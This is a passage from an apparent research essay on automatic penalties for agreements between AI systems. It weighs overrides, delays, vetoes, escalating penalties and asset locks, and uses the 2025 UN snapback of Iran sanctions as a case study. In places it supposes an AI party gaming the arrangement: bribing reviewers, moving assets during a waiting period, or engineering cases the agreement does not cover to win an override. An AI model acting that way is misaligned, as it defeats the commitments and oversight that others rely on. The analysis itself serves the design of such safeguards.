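Designers could restore some discretion to an automatic penalty by delaying it, letting a group veto it, or giving the decision to a neutral custodian. They could also start with a small penalty that grows, or lock the penalized system's assets instead of destroying them. Patell and Guest discuss temporary locks. Vetoes and growing penalties have older precedents, but nobody appears to have worked out how to use them in agreements between AI systems.

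### What an override has to distinguish

Without an override, the penalty has to exceed *G* / (*p* − *f*). That was about 11.2 in the earlier example, where a breach was worth 10 and the device fired after 90 percent of breaches and in 1 percent of honest months. With an override, those percentages are only the chances of an alarm. Call them *b* after a breach and *a* in an honest month. Let *q* be the chance that the penalty stands after a true alarm, and *w* the chance that it stands after a false one. The penalty then has to exceed

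*G* / (*qb* − *wa*).

Suppose that reviewers let the penalty stand after half of true alarms and 5 percent of false ones. The penalty must then exceed 10 / (0.5 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.01), or about 22.2. That is nearly twice as much as before, but an honest giver's average monthly loss falls from 0.11 to 0.011 because the reviewers cancel 19 of every 20 mistaken penalties.

If the reviewers tossed a coin instead, an honest giver would gain nothing, because it would suffer half as many mistaken penalties but each would have to be twice as large.

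| Reviewers | Penalty stands after a true alarm (*q*) | Penalty stands after a false alarm (*w*) | Smallest penalty that deters | Average monthly loss to an honest giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | 100 percent | 11.2 | 0.11 |
| Able to tell most true alarms from false ones | 50 percent | 5 percent | 22.2 | 0.011 |
| Tossing a coin | 50 percent | 50 percent | 22.5 | 0.11 |
| Bribed by guilty givers | 10 percent | 50 percent | 118 | 0.59 |

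Under the assumptions in the last row, a guilty giver arranges its bribe before the breach, while a false alarm takes an honest giver by surprise. This kind of override leaves the honest giver worse off than no override would.

The larger penalty also has to be available. If B has only 15 at stake, the automatic device deters a breach, because breaking the agreement adds about 13 to B's expected loss. With the discerning reviewers, a breach adds less than 7, and B gains by cheating. Discretion therefore helps only if the reviewers can tell true alarms from false ones and the penalty can be raised to make up for the guilty parties they release.

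### Waiting before the penalty falls

A waiting period mainly reduces errors that correct themselves, as the Patriot battery's mistake about the Tornado probably would have. A device can wait without anyone's judgment by firing only if the alarm lasts a whole day. Nobody can cancel the penalty, so the holder's reluctance to impose it has no effect. That reluctance matters again if the holder may use the day to call the penalty off.

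OpenAI's 30-minute rule pauses the AI agent if nobody acts. This default matters because, if the agent kept running until staff confirmed the alarm, a reluctant employee could prevent the penalty by doing nothing.

Waiting also gives a guilty party time to weaken the penalty. Suppose B has 50 on machines that A's key controls and can move 4 a day to machines that it does not. After ten days only 10 is left, which is no more than B gained by the breach. The device could freeze B's assets during the wait, but then an honest B would suffer a ten-day stoppage every time the sensor made a mistake.

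### Who can stop the penalty

Custodians of a split key have to agree before they can punish, whereas with a veto the device punishes by default and the custodians have to agree to stop it. In the earlier example, each of five custodians would punish only 30 detected breaches in 100, and when three had to agree to fire, they punished about 16 in 100. If four of them must instead agree to stop an automatic penalty, and each votes to spare a guilty B 70 times in 100, the penalty stands for about 47 detected breaches in 100.

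Requiring four of the five custodians to vote to stop a penalty can still catch mistakes. If each custodian votes to stop 95 percent of penalties after false alarms, only about 2 percent of those penalties stand. If all five had to agree, 83 percent of deserved penalties would stand, but so would 23 percent of mistaken ones. These figures assume that the custodians decide independently. If they were all afraid of B, they would all be reluctant to let penalties stand. Requiring four votes also makes it easier for A to abuse the device, because A can keep a mistaken penalty in force by bribing only two custodians.

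A neutral custodian reduces the risk of error when an injured party would otherwise judge its own case, as King John did in 1212. It does not help if the custodian relies on the same faulty sensor as everyone else. A neutral custodian can also be more reluctant to punish a breach, because it was not harmed, has nothing to gain from punishing, and may lose a tenant or make an enemy.

### Penalties that grow and penalties that end

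Under obstagium, the debtor's bill started small and rose every day that his guarantors stayed at the inn. A device could work similarly by taking 1 from B on the first day after an alarm, 2 on the second, 3 on the third and so on. B would lose 3 if it proved its innocence after two days, and 55 if it stayed in breach for ten. This reduces what B loses to a false trigger, but it doesn't make false triggers less frequent.

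A holder may hesitate less over taking 1 than over taking 55. But if a person has to approve every increase, they will hesitate again as the sums grow. A growing penalty also does little to deter a quick breach. If B can gain 10 in three days and then go back to keeping its promise, it loses only 6. The design therefore suits a continuing breach, such as withheld deliveries, better than an attack that is over in an afternoon.

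The fixed-term lock that Patell and Guest suggest also limits the harm of a mistake, since an honest B eventually gets its computers back. A holder should be less reluctant to impose it than to destroy the computers. The difficulty is that A and B may bargain over opening the lock. They have nothing to bargain over if it opens automatically on a fixed date. If A can open it early, B can offer A something to do so, and if it stays shut until A opens it, A can demand something in return, even from an innocent B. The lock may also do some permanent damage, because a rival could attack B while its computers are locked.

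### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

Patell and Guest's precedent for an automatic penalty is the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran, which combined a waiting period with a vote. In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. But the Security Council normally has to vote to impose sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed them.

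Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any participant in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. As the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains, a permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution. Russia and China had accepted this rule in advance, although it meant they could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

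The mechanism was automatic only after a government had triggered it by notifying the Council. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran exceeding the deal's limits from July 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). France, Germany and the United Kingdom did not notify the Council until 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so was due to expire. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, against a limit of 3.67 percent, and its stockpile was nearly 50 times the permitted size. The three governments may have thought the threat more useful than the sanctions, much as a hostage is more useful alive than dead. They would soon have lost the threat anyway when their power expired.

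Iran may also have had little left to lose, because the United States had withdrawn from the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, more than a year before the inspectors found Iran over the limits. Iran argued that the remaining participants had not done enough to preserve the benefits it had been promised. Its position resembled that of a hostage giver who loses the hostage despite keeping his word, which weakens any further threat.

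The 30 days gave the parties time to bargain. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records that diplomacy intensified in August and September but produced nothing that satisfied everyone. On 19 September the Council failed to adopt a draft that would have continued the sanctions relief. A week later China and Russia proposed extending the deadline to 18 April 2026, with a further extension possible, but their proposal also failed. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

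Russia, China and Iran called the three governments' notice "null and void". They argued that the three had broken their commitments under the deal and had not exhausted its dispute procedure. The three replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020, as the deal's coordinator confirmed at the time. Russia and China also maintain that all of Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025. These objections were about whether the three were entitled to trigger the penalty, not whether Iran had exceeded the limits. As in the Welsh revolt of 1212, one side claimed that the other had offended first.

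### How far states have applied the sanctions

The restored sanctions oblige states to stop selling Iran arms and missile technology and to freeze certain assets, but each government has to carry them out itself. The G7 foreign ministers and the European Union's foreign policy chief welcomed the sanctions. Russia said there was no basis for re-establishing the committee that supervises them.

That committee could not work because the Council's members could not agree on a chair. In March 2026, Russia and China objected even to holding a meeting on the subject, but the Council voted 11 to 2 to go ahead, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Diplomats told The National that the two governments had also rejected eight candidates whom the UN Secretariat proposed in April for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). On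 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate.

Resolution 2231 had reversed the vote on restoring the sanctions so that a veto could not prevent it, but extending the panel's mandate needed an ordinary resolution, which Russia and China could block. Britain insisted to the General Assembly that the sanctions still bind every member state (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*). By 1 October, the United States was seeking a new body to monitor them (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). France had said it would study how to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is to copy the monitoring team that several governments set up after Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea (The Siasat Daily, *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

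It is hard to say how many states enforce the sanctions, because the Council never approved the experts who would have investigated evasion, and a speech supporting the sanctions does not prove that a government's customs officers are stopping shipments. The dispute does show that a penalty can be automatic in law but discretionary in execution. The vote could not stop the sanctions from legally returning, but a government that rejects them can still decline to enforce them.

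For AI systems, a device that cuts the power to B's computers would avoid this problem because it needs no help from other parties. A device that only announces a penalty would still depend on others to enforce it. If five systems had promised to stop trading with B after an alarm, any of them could claim that the alarm was invalid and continue trading.

### Cases nobody foresaw

The main objection to an override is that it invites bargaining and pressure after a breach, when the parties most want to renegotiate. B can offer to pay to have the penalty lifted, or threaten the people or systems that hold the override. For example, Iranian officials indicated that Iran might leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in response to snapback. Such a threat gives other governments a reason to seek a compromise, whatever the rule requires.

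Patell and Guest are unsure whether an automatic penalty should include a "short-circuit mechanism" like the Council's vote. They worry that a state made overwhelmingly powerful by AI could use the mechanism to escape punishment. But without one, the penalty would be inflexible and might lead to disastrous false positives. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the problems that could arise between AI agents, and suggests research on keeping humans involved.

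The best argument for an override is that no contract can cover every case. A and B might remember to excuse floods but forget about strikes. The device would then punish B for a failure caused by a strike, even though both might have agreed to an exception if they had thought of it.

A case of this kind arose in August 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. It argued, in a document circulated by the United Nations (2020), that Resolution 2231 gave "the United States" a fixed right to start the process, and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not change this. The remaining participants and the Council's president replied that it no longer had that right. When the United States announced in September that the sanctions had returned, UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that the uncertainty prevented him from proceeding.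 The Biden administration reversed the American position in February 2021.

In 2020, a program would have restored the sanctions if it checked the notice against the resolution's list of participants, but not if it checked whether the sender still took part in the deal. Human discretion prevented a penalty that most participants considered invalid. But the same freedom to dispute a notice let Russia and China reject the sanctions in 2025, even though the governments that sent that year's notice had never left the deal.

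AI systems might foresee more cases than diplomats do, and so need an override less often. But B could look for situations that the agreement does not mention, or create one, and then ask for an override because nobody had planned for it. The parties could limit this by allowing reviewers to decide only whether an alarm was mistaken, not whether to forgive a breach. Such reviewers could clear B if a dusty lens on the counter had caused a false alarm. They could not have settled the American claim of 2020, because everyone agreed that the United States had left the deal and disagreed only about what followed from that.
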